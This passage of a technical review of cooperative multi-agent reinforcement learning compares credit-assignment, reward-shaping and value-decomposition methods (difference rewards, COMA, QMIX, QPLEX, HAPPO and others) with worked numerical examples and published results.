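The main test was cloud scheduling, where agents assign incoming jobs to servers and share a penalty for queues and energy use. MAPPO and IPPO failed to learn competitive policies with ordinary neural networks in about twenty tuning runs with two or five agents. Yang and Liu therefore used simple linear models for MAPPO, IPPO and DG-PG, and trained the first two for 500 episodes and DG-PG for 200. With two agents, the three methods did about equally well. With five, DG-PG reached a reward of −10.97, compared with −21.63 for MAPPO and −23.04 for IPPO. With ten, DG-PG reached −9.69, compared with −29.40 for MAPPO and −28.71 for IPPO.

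The widening gap fits the theory of cross-agent noise, but it doesn't isolate the cause. DG-PG's agents had a model of good scheduling that the others lacked, so they might have done better even with equally noisy signals. In one tuning run, Yang and Liu gave MAPPO a potential-based bonus for even loads, but the bonus was negligible. The failures with neural networks also began at two agents, where each agent has only one teammate to add noise.

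Yang and Liu then used DG-PG to train teams of up to 1,500 agents on cloud scheduling and on power dispatch, where each agent controls a generator and the team must match supply to demand cheaply. They compared it with hand-written controllers. In scheduling, Best-Fit sends each job to the fullest server that can still take it. In power dispatch, a greedy central controller sets the generators one after another to minimise the predicted loss at the next step. Yang and Liu left out MAPPO and IPPO, which they say fail to converge at these team sizes, and mean-field methods, which assume interchangeable agents.

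| Agents | Scheduling, DG-PG | Scheduling, Best-Fit | Power, DG-PG | Power, greedy controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13.19 | −12.15 | −13.99 | −19.66 |
| 100 | −10.84 | −10.77 | −16.30 | −18.02 |
| 200 | −10.51 | −10.58 | −14.72 | −17.70 |
| 1,500 | −10.41 | −10.66 | −13.83 | −18.15 |

At every size, DG-PG came within 10% of its final training reward in fewer than ten episodes on average. In scheduling with 1,500 agents, this took about 35 minutes on a laptop. These results are impressive for teams this large, but two features of the set-up make the task easier than the number of agents suggests. First, all the agents share one network, so a larger team supplies more training data per episode. Ten agents supply about 120,000 decisions, and teams of a hundred or more supply a capped 440,000. Second, in the largest scheduling task, each agent chooses among 75 clusters of 20 servers,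 and a built-in Best-Fit rule then picks the server.

### Does the guidance change what the team learns?

Yang and Liu claim that DG-PG avoids the usual risk of reward shaping because it preserves the stationary points of the original objective, which are the joint policies where its gradient is zero and learning stops. They prove this for policies flexible enough to move the system in any direction, but the proof requires more than they acknowledge.

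Suppose learning from the team reward alone has stopped while the system is away from the reference in some state it visits. By the third assumption, moving towards the reference would raise the return. A flexible enough policy could make that move, so the gradient can't be zero, which contradicts the supposition that learning has stopped. Every stationary point must therefore put the system exactly on the reference in every state it visits. Yet Yang and Liu also write that the reference need not be reachable, and with indivisible jobs it often isn't. If no policy can stay on the reference, the assumptions imply that the original objective has no stationary points for the theorem to preserve.

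The third assumption is also doubtful for Yang and Liu's own scheduling task. They prove that moving towards the reference makes the loads more even, but they assume that this raises the return. The reward contains no term for even loads, and its energy penalty divides each server's load by its efficiency. Take two servers of equal capacity with efficiencies of 0.70 and 1.08, the lowest and highest in their simulation, and a total load of 10. The reference puts 5 on each server, which gives an energy sum of 5/0.70 + 5/1.08 = 11.8. Putting 2 on the less efficient server and 8 on the other gives 10.3. As long as no queues form, moving from there towards the reference lowers the reward. Best-Fit's scores are further evidence against the assumption, since it packs jobs together instead of spreading them and still beats DG-PG with up to 100 agents.

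When the model is only approximately right, the guidance can shift where learning stops, as ordinary shaping can. The shift seems small in scheduling. With 50 agents, a guidance weight of 0.2 gave a best reward of −8.75, against −9.04 for a weight of 0.8, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. But DG-PG relies most on the model in the largest teams, where noise makes it hard for the team reward to correct the model's mistakes.

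Preserving every stationary point isn't always desirable either. In the lifting game, the reference "all robots at the lift" violates the third assumption, because sending a few more robots there usually lowers the reward. Strong guidance towards that reference would still lead the team to the 10 points, because it would remove the worse equilibrium where every robot tidies shelves.

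## Can each agent get its own reward without changing the team's goal?

An agent can have its own reward without changing the team's goal if that reward differs from the team reward only by an amount the agent can't influence. Subtracting such an amount doesn't change the agent's best choice, and it can remove much of the cross-agent noise. Difference rewards and potential-based shaping both rely on this principle. Rewards that violate it sometimes train teams faster, but they can also make a team learn suboptimal behavior.

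### Difference rewards

Amato traces difference rewards to work by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer in 2001. Agent i receives the team reward minus what the team would have earned if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ, such as staying put:

Dᵢ(**u**) = R(**u**) − R(**u**₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

The second term doesn't contain uᵢ. If agent i switches to another action uᵢ′ while its teammates repeat theirs, that term cancels:

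Dᵢ(uᵢ′, **u**₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(uᵢ, **u**₋ᵢ) = R(uᵢ′, **u**₋ᵢ) − R(uᵢ, **u**₋ᵢ).

A switch of action that raises the agent's difference reward therefore raises the team reward by the same amount. The equilibria also stay the same, including the bad ones. In the climbing game, difference rewards shift an agent's average rewards for actions a, b and c equally, so both agents still drift towards c.

Suppose three warehouse robots each visit a shelf or stay at the dock. The north shelf is worth 6, the south shelf 4 and the east shelf 1, and each shelf's value counts only once, however many robots visit it. Robots 1 and 2 go north and robot 3 goes south, so the team earns 10. Without robot 1, robot 2 would still have collected the 6, so robot 1's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0. Robot 2's is also 0, and robot 3's is 10 − 6 = 4. If robot 1 goes east instead, the team earns 11 and robot 1's difference reward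 is 11 − 10 = 1.

Wolpert and Tumer judged an agent's reward by its factoredness and learnability, which Agogino and Tumer later plotted as alignment and sensitivity. A factored reward rises and falls with the team reward, and a learnable one depends mostly on the agent's own action. The shelf example compares three possible rewards for robot 1.

| Reward for robot 1 | If it goes north | If it goes east | Effect of robot 3 staying at the dock |
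|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 11 | −4 |
| Value of the shelf it visits | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The team reward gives robot 1 the right incentive but varies with what robot 3 does. Using the shelf's value as the reward removes that variation, but it leads robot 1 to the north shelf, where it adds nothing. The difference reward avoids both problems. It still depends on robot 2, as it should, because robot 1's reward for going to the north shelf would rise from 0 to 6 if robot 2 left. When the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, the difference reward removes cross-agent noise entirely, for a team of any size.

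Foerster and colleagues point out two practical difficulties. Working out what would have happened if an agent had taken a default action requires a simulator or an estimate of the reward function, and each agent needs a separate comparison. The designer also has to choose the default action, and the right choice is often unclear.

Difference rewards have another problem in tasks with more than one step, because an agent's earlier actions can change the situation in which the later comparison is made. Suppose a robot can close a door that its teammates need. If it leaves the door open, they deliver a crate worth 10 without its help. If it closes the door and reopens it at the next step, the delay reduces the team's reward to 9. The robot's difference reward at that next step is 10 − 10 = 0 if it left the door open, and 9 − 0 = 9 if it closed the door and then reopened it. The robot therefore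 learns to close and reopen the door, even though this lowers the team's reward.

Comparing whole episodes fixes this. If the robot had been idle from the start, the door would have stayed open and the team would have earned 10, so leaving the door open scores 0 and closing it scores −1. But the designer has to simulate a complete extra episode for each agent, including how its teammates would have reacted.

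### When one robot makes no difference

Difference rewards give little guidance in tightly coupled tasks. Suppose a crate is worth 10 and takes three robots to lift. With one or two robots at the crate, removing one changes nothing, so each robot's difference reward is 0. The same is true with four. Each robot gets 10 only when exactly three are there, so three robots have to end up at the crate by chance before difference rewards can help.

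Aida Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed a remedy called D++ in 2016. It adds imaginary copies of a robot until the team reward rises, then gives the robot a reward equal to the increase divided by the number of copies. The robot gets the ordinary difference reward if adding copies wouldn't improve on it.

| Robots at the crate | Team reward | Difference reward for each | D++ for each |
|---|---|---|---|
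| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that reaches the crate alone needs two imaginary partners, so it gets 10/2 = 5. The robots can now discover the crate one at a time. If each robot visits the crate in one out of ten tries, it earns something within about ten tries, whereas three particular robots would arrive together only once in a thousand tries.

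However, D++ can change the team's goal, because it rewards an agent as if partners had joined it, even though they may never come or could earn the team more elsewhere. Suppose a team has three robots. Lifting a crate takes all three and earns the team 8 points, while each robot that tidies shelves earns it 3, so the team does best when all three tidy and earn 9. Under D++, the first robot to leave for the crate gets 8/2 = 4, which is more than the 3 for tidying. The second and third robots each get 8 for joining, so the team ends up with 8 points instead of 9.

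### COMA's learned comparison

COMA avoids both the simulator and the default action. It takes its centralised critic's estimate Q(s, **u**) for the team's actual joint action and subtracts the counterfactual baseline, which averages the estimates over the actions the agent might have taken:

Aᵢ(s, **u**) = Q(s, **u**) − Σ πᵢ(uᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (**u**₋ᵢ, uᵢ′)),

where the sum runs over agent i's possible actions uᵢ′. In the shelf example, going east gives the team 11 and robot 1's other actions all give 10. If robot 1 goes east with probability 0.2, the average is 10.2. Going east has an advantage of 0.8, and everything else has an advantage of −0.2.

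The average depends on the agent's own policy, which is the very thing it is learning. Foerster and colleagues note that this would create a circular dependence for a value-based learner, and that earlier researchers used default actions for this reason. In a policy gradient, the problem disappears. Write b for the average, which is the same whichever action the agent takes. Its expected contribution to the gradient is

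Σ πᵢ(uᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(uᵢ) b = b ∇ Σ πᵢ(uᵢ) = b ∇ 1 = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline changes the noise in the gradient and leaves the expected direction alone.

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles with teams of three to five units and 35 training runs per method. They compared it with independent learners and with a version that kept the centralised critic but subtracted an ordinary estimate of the state's value. They also wrote a simple rule that made the units run into range and attack one enemy at a time. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

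| Team | Simple rule | Better independent learner | Centralised critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA won more battles than the other learners on every map, but the counterfactual baseline accounts for only 4 to 10 percentage points of its lead. On three of the four maps, centralising the critic made a larger difference. With the mixed team, every learner did worse than the simple rule.

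In these battles, the team scored points at every step for damage inflicted and lost some for damage taken. Even with this dense reward, Foerster and colleagues found that exploration limited larger teams more than the centralised critic did.

### Fair shares can be bad incentives

Difference rewards needn't add up to the team reward. In the first shelf example they total 4, although the team earned 10. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole amount. Let v(S) be what the team would earn if only the agents in group S acted and the rest took their default actions. If v is 0 when nobody acts, agent i's share is

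φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

summed over every group S that excludes agent i. An easier way to think of it is that the agents join in a random order, and each gets the average amount by which its arrival raises the reward. With robots 1 and 2 at the north shelf, each arrives before the other half the time, so each gets half of the 6. Robot 3 gets 4, and the three shares add up to 10.

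This is a reasonable way to divide a reward the team has already earned, but it can be a bad incentive. Robot 1 gets 3 for going north and only 1 for going east, even though the team earns more if it goes east. Unlike the difference reward, robot 1's share depends partly on how much credit it takes that would otherwise go to robot 2.

Shapley values don't help with discovery either. If a crate needs three robots and only two are there, every group earns 0, so both robots get nothing. When three lift it, each gets 3.33.

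Exact Shapley values require the reward for all 2^n groups of agents, which is about a million for twenty agents. Sampling can estimate them with far fewer calculations. The designer draws random orders, adds the agents one by one in each order, and averages what each agent contributes. If an agent's contributions all lie within a range of M, 100 orders give a standard error of at most M/20. For twenty agents, that takes about 2,000 reward calculations.

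Sampling is less accurate when coupling is high. If a reward of M needs all 100 agents in a team, an agent contributes M only when it comes last in the order, so its share is M/100. With 100 random orders, the standard error is also about M/100.

### Potential-based shaping for a team

Potential-based shaping doesn't require estimating what would have happened without an agent. It adds a reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, and over an episode these discounted rewards sum to −Φ(s₀) if the final potential is zero. The agents can't influence the starting state s₀, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

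Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used this argument in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to prove their result for single agents. They also showed that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best. They traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards without this form.

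Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to teams. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers an agent's return by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so its best response to its teammates doesn't change. This holds for every agent, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same, even if only some agents receive the shaping reward.

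A team usually has several equilibria, though, and shaping can change which one it reaches. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. They did 100 training runs of 100,000 episodes for each version of the reward.

| Reward | Learned joint policy |
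|---|---|
| No shaping | The optimum, worth 10, in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | The optimum in 100% |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The optimum in 0%; the agents settle on the safe branch |
| Bonus for mismatching, not potential-based | The agents learn to mismatch and lose 10 |

Only the ordinary bonus changed the team's goal. The guarantee held for the bad potential, which never made mismatching an equilibrium, but that potential left the team little chance of reaching the optimum.

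Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same choices as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). This helps explain these results. A single agent can eventually correct bad initial estimates under the usual conditions for Q-learning, but a team may settle into an inferior equilibrium first.

### Someone still has to supply the potential

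If the designer could use the optimal value of every state as that state's potential, the agents would hardly need to learn, because the shaped reward would immediately show whether a joint action was a mistake. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. A potential over joint states also runs into the same exponential growth as novelty bonuses.

Designers therefore use simple potentials, often a sum with one term per agent, such as its distance from a goal. Such a sum can guide a robot to a crate, but expressing that a third robot is worth far more than a second one takes a different potential, such as one based on the number of robots at the crate. It could add 3 points for each robot there, up to three. Like D++, it would reward the first robot for arriving, but it would also take the points back if the robot left or the episode ended. In a multi-step version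 of the tidying task, tidying, which earns 9, would remain the team optimum. The designer would still have to know that the crate matters and that lifting it takes three robots.

In 2014, Devlin and Kudenko, with Logan Yliniemi and Kagan Tumer, combined potentials with difference rewards in two ways. One method sets each agent's potential to the reward the team would earn without that agent. This keeps the guarantee about equilibria and needs no expert knowledge of the task, but it needs that counterfactual reward. The other adds a hand-made potential to the difference reward, which helps when the designer knows something useful about the task.

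### Splitting up a delayed reward

In many tasks, the team receives a reward only at the end of an episode. Redistribution methods train a network to divide that reward among the agents and the steps that led to it. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (She, Gupta and Kochenderfer) proposes one such network. It also gives a simple example in which agents have an incentive to follow different policies when they receive their own redistributed rewards than when they share them.

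Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that redistribution is safe. Its guarantee requires a potential that depends only on the state and has the same value at the end of every episode. With γ = 1, we could define an agent's potential as the total credit it has received so far, so that each reward is a change in potential. But any rewards can be described this way, including points for picking up and dropping the same screw. The final value of this potential is the agent's share of the result, which depends on what the agent did.

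Making the shares add up to the team reward doesn't solve this. The Shapley values in the shelf example do add up to it, but if robot 1 receives its share on top of the team reward, it gets 10 + 3 = 13 for going north and 11 + 1 = 12 for going east. It therefore goes north, and the team gets 10 instead of 11.

### Learning from a reward with the wrong goal

A reward that changes the goal can still be useful early in training, provided that the team's real goal takes over later. OpenAI Five is the best-known example. In 2019, this system of five neural-network players beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Its developers gave each hero a hand-made reward ρᵢ for things like gold, experience and kills, then mixed it with the team's average ρ̄:

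rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" mixes each hero's own reward with the team average, using a weight τ called "team spirit" that increases during training. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward.

Lowering team spirit (τ) reduces cross-agent noise. A hero's mixed reward gives its own reward a weight of 1 − 0.8τ and each teammate's a weight of 0.2τ. If the five rewards are independent and have equal variance, teammates together contribute four times as much variance as the hero itself at τ = 1, but 0.11 times as much at τ = 0.5.

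But low team spirit also encourages selfish play. Suppose a hero can take 1 point that would otherwise have been worth 2 to a teammate. Its reward changes by (1 − 0.8τ) − 0.4τ = 1 − 1.2τ, so taking the point increases its reward whenever τ is below about 0.83. A team that trained only at τ = 0.5 would learn to do this. The developers started with a low τ, which let the heroes learn basic skills from a clear signal before they had to give up reward for one another.

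*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) keeps the true reward separate from the assistance rewards, which help agents learn, throughout training. In its method, MATE, each agent has one policy for the true reward and one for each assistance reward. A controller that learns only from the true reward chooses which policy to follow at each step. All the policies learn from all the experience, with a correction for actions that another policy chose. MERL similarly kept its distance reward separate from the team reward in the rover task.

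Yang and colleagues tested MATE in StarCraft battles with three marines. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the assistance reward was given for dealing damage but not for staying alive. Training on wins alone failed because the reward was too sparse. Agents that trained directly on the assistance reward, alone or added to the true one, won about half their battles. Agents trained with MATE won close to 100%, with either MAPPO or QMIX, a value-decomposition method. IRAT, an earlier method that gives each agent two policies, did about as well with MAPPO.

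The policies trained on the assistance reward already won half the battles, so the controller had plenty of wins to learn from. If those policies never won, the controller would have as little to learn from as a team without them. The test also used only three marines, so it doesn't show how well the method works for large teams.

### Learning a dense reward by ranking

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a network to supply the dense reward, so the designer doesn't have to. It alternates between training the agents and training the reward network.

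1. The agents learn from the network's current reward, which replaces the true one, and the method stores 16-step segments of what they did.
2. It draws pairs of segments and checks in which one each agent earned more true reward.
3. If the network's rewards for the two segments add up to x and y, it gives the first segment a probability of eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ) of being the better one. Training adjusts the network to make the correct ranking more likely.

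Abboud and Gal prove that a learned reward preserves the Nash equilibria if, for any fixed teammate policies, it ranks an agent's possible episodes exactly as the true reward does. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that teammates' actions are predictable, but the agents in the experiments sample their actions from their policies.

Randomness matters because two rewards can rank individual episodes the same way but rank averages over episodes differently. Suppose three possible episodes have true returns of 0, 6 and 10, and the learned reward gives them 0, 4 and 10, which preserves their order. Under the true reward, a certain 6 is better than an even chance of 0 or 10, which averages 5. Under the learned reward, the certain option is worth only 4 and the gamble still averages 5, so the agent prefers to gamble.

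In the experiments, 8, 16 or 32 agents had to keep reaching new destinations on a 20 by 20 grid full of obstacles. Each agent earned 0.01 for every waypoint it reached along a planner's route, but the environment delivered these rewards in a lump every 20 steps. Abboud and Gal compared ARMS both to no shaping and to a potential based on grid distance to the destination, which ignores obstacles and so is a rather weak baseline. The table shows results with IPPO. The rewards are totals over training, and the goals are the number of destinations the whole team reached in a 256-step episode after training with ARMS.

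| Agents | Reward, no shaping | Reward, potential-based | Reward, ARMS | Goals, ARMS | Goals, ARMS with more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 | 2.6 | 30 |

ARMS earned far more reward than either alternative. With five actions per agent, the number of joint actions rises from 390,625 for 8 agents to about 2 × 10^22 for 32, yet the reward fell by only 2% with ARMS, 8% with no shaping and 24% with the potential. All the teams had the same total number of agent actions to learn from, so the larger teams trained for fewer steps. The length of the delay between payments mattered more than the number of agents. With 16 agents, increasing the delay from 10 steps to 30 cut the reward from 1,619 to 763 with no shaping and from 2,249 to 1,800 with ARMS. ARMS had no advantage when there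 was no delay.

But the agents with these high rewards almost never reached their destinations. They had learned to move back and forth over the same waypoint, which earned them a small reward about every other step. The environment's own reward had this flaw, and ARMS learned to reproduce it. Keeping the original goal is only useful if the original reward describes what the designer wants.

More exploration reduced the problem, although 32 agents still reached only about 30 destinations per episode, or roughly one each. With this setting, ARMS also had fewer collisions on 50 new maps. A team of 32 had 4.3 collisions per step, against 6.6 with the potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal give the number of destinations reached only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether its agents reached more than they would have with the alternatives.

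## Can the joint choice be split into smaller choices?

A team can split its joint choice into one small choice per agent if each agent has its own value function and the agents' highest-valued actions together form the best joint action. *QTRAN* (Son et al., 2019) calls this condition individual-global-max. When it holds, n agents with a actions each can replace one search over a^n joint actions with n searches over a actions. Twenty warehouse robots with five actions each then compare 100 values instead of about 95 trillion. The hard part is learning individual value functions that meet the condition.

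### Adding up the agents' values

The simplest approach is to make the team's value a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, VDN, which Amato credits with starting the modern trend. It assumes that

Q_tot(**h**, **u**) = Q₁(h₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, uₙ).

An agent that switches to an action it values more highly raises the sum of the agents' values, whatever its teammates do. The best joint action therefore consists of each agent's individually best action.

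1. Each agent's network reads the agent's own history and outputs a value for each of its actions.
2. VDN adds up the values of the actions the agents took.
3. It compares this sum with the team reward plus the discounted sum of every agent's highest value at the next step.
4. It adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference.

Agents don't need individual rewards, because fitting the team reward produces the split. After training, each agent chooses its actions using its own network.

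Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on two-agent maze tasks. Centralised learning often produced one active agent and one "lazy" one, because the lazy agent's exploration disrupted what the active one had learned. VDN did much better than both centralised and independent learners, especially when the agents shared network weights or information.

### Where a sum chooses wrongly

In a game from Son and colleagues, two agents each choose A, B or C. The table gives the payoffs and, in brackets, the closest values that a sum can produce if the agents try all nine joint actions equally often.

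| First agent's action | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (−6.2) | −12 (−4.9) | −12 (−4.9) |
| B | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |
| C | −12 (−4.9) | 0 (−3.6) | 0 (−3.6) |

If the first agent switches from B to A, the team gains 20 when the second agent plays A and loses 12 when it plays B. A sum of per-agent values must assign the switch the same value in both cases. The best fit therefore ranks each agent's actions by their average payoffs, which are −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C. Averages of this kind misled independent learners in the climbing game. The agents avoid A and earn 0 instead of 8. In the experiment, VDN's agents chose C and B after 20,000 steps of random exploration.

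A sum can also cause a mistake in a game where it ranks the actions correctly. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two steps. In the first step, one agent chooses which of two games the team will play in the second. The first game always gives a reward of 7. In the second game, each agent chooses A or B, and the team's reward is 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. The sum that best fits these rewards values the best joint action at 6.5 instead of 8. VDN therefore picks the first game and gets 7, although its agents would both have chosen B in the second game and got 8.

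### A mix that never reverses an agent's preference

Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights can't be negative. The team's value then never falls when an agent's own value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0.

This is enough to guarantee individual-global-max. If the agents start from any joint action and switch one at a time to the actions they value most, no switch lowers the team's value, so the final joint action is at least as good as the first. During training, another network sets the mixing weights from the full state, so the mix can vary with the situation.

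QMIX can represent the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 exactly, and it earned the 8 in the two-step game. It can't exactly represent a reward for which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at the same time, as in Son and colleagues' table. QMIX's agents earned 0 there too. Son and colleagues attribute this to the restriction to monotonic mixes, but that is only part of the explanation, because training produced a worse fit than the restriction allows. QMIX learned values close to −8 whenever either agent plays A and 0 otherwise, which gives a total squared error of 320 over the nine cells. A monotonic mix that gives 8 when both play A and −6 everywhere else has an error of only 288, and it would lead both agents to play A, the best joint choice.

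*QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) includes a harder version of the game, in which the team also earns 6 if both agents play B or both play C. Here the monotonic restriction does cause the failure, because the best monotonic mix that chooses A has an error of 486, while one that avoids A has an error of only 344.

Rashid and colleagues also tested QMIX in 14 StarCraft battles with teams of up to 27 units. It had the highest average win rate, ahead of VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA.

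### Representing every case that can be split

Son and colleagues' QTRAN keeps an unrestricted estimate of each joint action's value alongside a sum of individual values. After a correction for what the agents can't observe, the sum must equal the estimate at the joint action the agents prefer and be at least as high as the estimate everywhere else. In the table above, QTRAN learned a sum of 8.0 for both agents playing A, and 6.1 for A and B, whose true reward is −12. The 6.1 is far too high, but it is below 8.0, so both agents correctly choose A.

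Enforcing this condition exactly would require checking all a^n joint actions. QTRAN instead adds a penalty when the joint actions it samples violate the condition. This worked in small tests, such as a hunting game with two or four predators that penalises lone catches. With four predators and a high penalty, agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey, while those trained with the better version of QTRAN kept improving. But QTRAN did poorly in StarCraft. Rashid and colleagues found that it barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy battles, and it came last in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

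QPLEX, Wang and colleagues' own method, builds the condition into the network. Each agent's advantage Aᵢ is 0 for its best action and zero or negative for the others, and the team's value is

Q_tot(**u**) = V + Σ λᵢ(**u**) Aᵢ(uᵢ), with every λᵢ above 0.

No joint action can be worth more than V, the value when every agent takes its best action. The weights λᵢ can differ for each joint action, so the other joint actions can have any value below V. QPLEX can represent Son and colleagues' table with V equal to 8 and an advantage of −1 for each agent that chooses B or C. When only one agent does so, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. When both do, weights of 4 each give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every value function that satisfies individual-global-max.

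A team may not find the right values even if its method can represent them. For their matrix games, Wang and colleagues sampled all joint actions uniformly so that exploration wouldn't affect the results, which is feasible with nine joint actions but not with 95 trillion. Still, QPLEX did well on larger tasks. Over 17 StarCraft battles with 2 to 27 units, its average win rate was at least ten percentage points higher than any other tested method's.

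### Can agents that choose separately coordinate?

*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that choose their actions independently face a limit that better value functions can't remove. In its example, exactly two of five drones must climb. If every drone climbs with the same probability, the best probability is 0.4, at which the team succeeds only 34.56% of the time.

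This number depends on the drones being interchangeable. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team always succeeds without communication. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar game in which one half of the team must choose 0 and the other half 1. They prove that agents sharing one policy can earn at most 2/2^n of the best reward, or 1/512 for ten agents. A simple remedy is to give the shared network an input that identifies the agent it is controlling, as Rashid and colleagues do.

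Splitting the joint choice has a real limit when the right combination of actions depends on information that no single agent has. Gupta and colleagues' method builds a graph with one node for each action of each agent, so twenty robots with five actions each need 100 nodes, and learns which actions fit together. Each agent receives a summary of the graph before it acts. In coordination games with partial observability, their agents succeeded 80–95% of the time, compared with 10–25% for other methods. But the summary draws on every agent's observations, so some of the gain may come from sharing information while acting.

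### Coordination graphs

A designer can keep the interactions that matter and drop the rest, instead of giving each agent a separate value. A coordination graph has one node per agent and an edge between any two agents whose payoffs depend on each other. The team's value is then a sum of small payoff tables, one per edge, which correspond to the pair terms in the earlier expansion of the reward. A graph with a single edge can represent Son and colleagues' table exactly.

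*Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) gives an example with four agents in a chain:

Q(**u**) = Q₁₂(u₁, u₂) + Q₂₃(u₂, u₃) + Q₃₄(u₃, u₄).

Variable elimination finds the best joint action exactly. If each agent has five actions, it works as follows.

1. For each action of agent 2, it finds agent 1's best reply and records its value. This takes 5 × 5 = 25 calculations, after which agent 1 drops out.
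2. It adds the recorded values to the table for agents 2 and 3, then finds agent 2's best reply to each action of agent 3.
3. It does the same for agent 3's replies to agent 4.
4. It picks agent 4's best action and reads the recorded replies backwards to get everyone else's.

This takes about 80 calculations instead of 625. A chain of twenty robots takes about 480 instead of 95 trillion.

The amount of computation depends on the shape of the graph. When an agent drops out, the algorithm must record its best reply to every combination of its remaining neighbours' actions, which links those neighbours together. The induced width w is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when it drops out, and the computation is at most on the order of n × a^(w+1). The induced width is 1 for a chain and 2 for a ring. For a hundred robots in a 10 by 10 grid, it is 10, so the largest tables involve 5^11,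 or about 49 million, combinations, far fewer than the 8 × 10^69 joint actions. If every agent is linked to every other, w is n − 1 and the computation again grows as a^n.

The width also depends on the order in which agents are eliminated. In a star-shaped graph, eliminating the outer agents first gives a width of 1, while eliminating the hub first links all the others together. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming* (2015) notes that effective rules of thumb exist.

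*Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) learns the payoff tables with neural networks. To choose actions, neighbouring agents repeatedly exchange messages about the value of their best replies, which often settles on an answer even in graphs with loops. With no edges, the method reduces to VDN. A designer usually has to supply the graph before training. Connecting every pair of agents removes the need to choose a graph, but *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (2021) shows that even approximating the best joint action in such a graph is NP-hard. Its method picks a different loop-free graph for each situation, which keeps the search fast.

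### Choosing in order

The agents can also choose one after another, each taking account of the earlier choices. Kuba and colleagues provide the theory. Suppose the first m agents take particular actions and the rest follow their current policies. The advantage of agent m is the change in expected return due to its action, given the actions of the agents before it. These changes add up to the advantage of the whole joint action:

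A(u₁, …, uₙ) = A₁(u₁) + A₂(u₁, u₂) + … + Aₙ(u₁, …, uₙ).

This decomposition is exact for any team reward and any order of agents, unlike VDN's sum, because each agent's term can depend on the actions of all the agents before it. If every agent finds an action with a positive advantage given the earlier agents' choices, the joint action is better than the team's current behaviour.

Kuba and colleagues' algorithm HAPPO applies this idea to training. The agents update their policies one at a time, and each takes into account the updates already made. Suppose two agents choose numbers that average −0.25 and 0.25, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. If both agents update at once, the first moves up because its partner is positive, and the second moves down because its partner is negative. With steps of size 1, they reach 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to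 −0.56. If the second agent waits for the first to update, it moves up instead, and the expected reward rises to 0.75 × 1.25 = 0.94.

In theory, updating agents one at a time never lowers the return if values are exact and step sizes are limited, but the team can still get stuck at an inferior equilibrium. HAPPO, which updates agents this way, beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on every robotics and StarCraft task tested in the 2021 experiments. Once trained, its agents act simultaneously.

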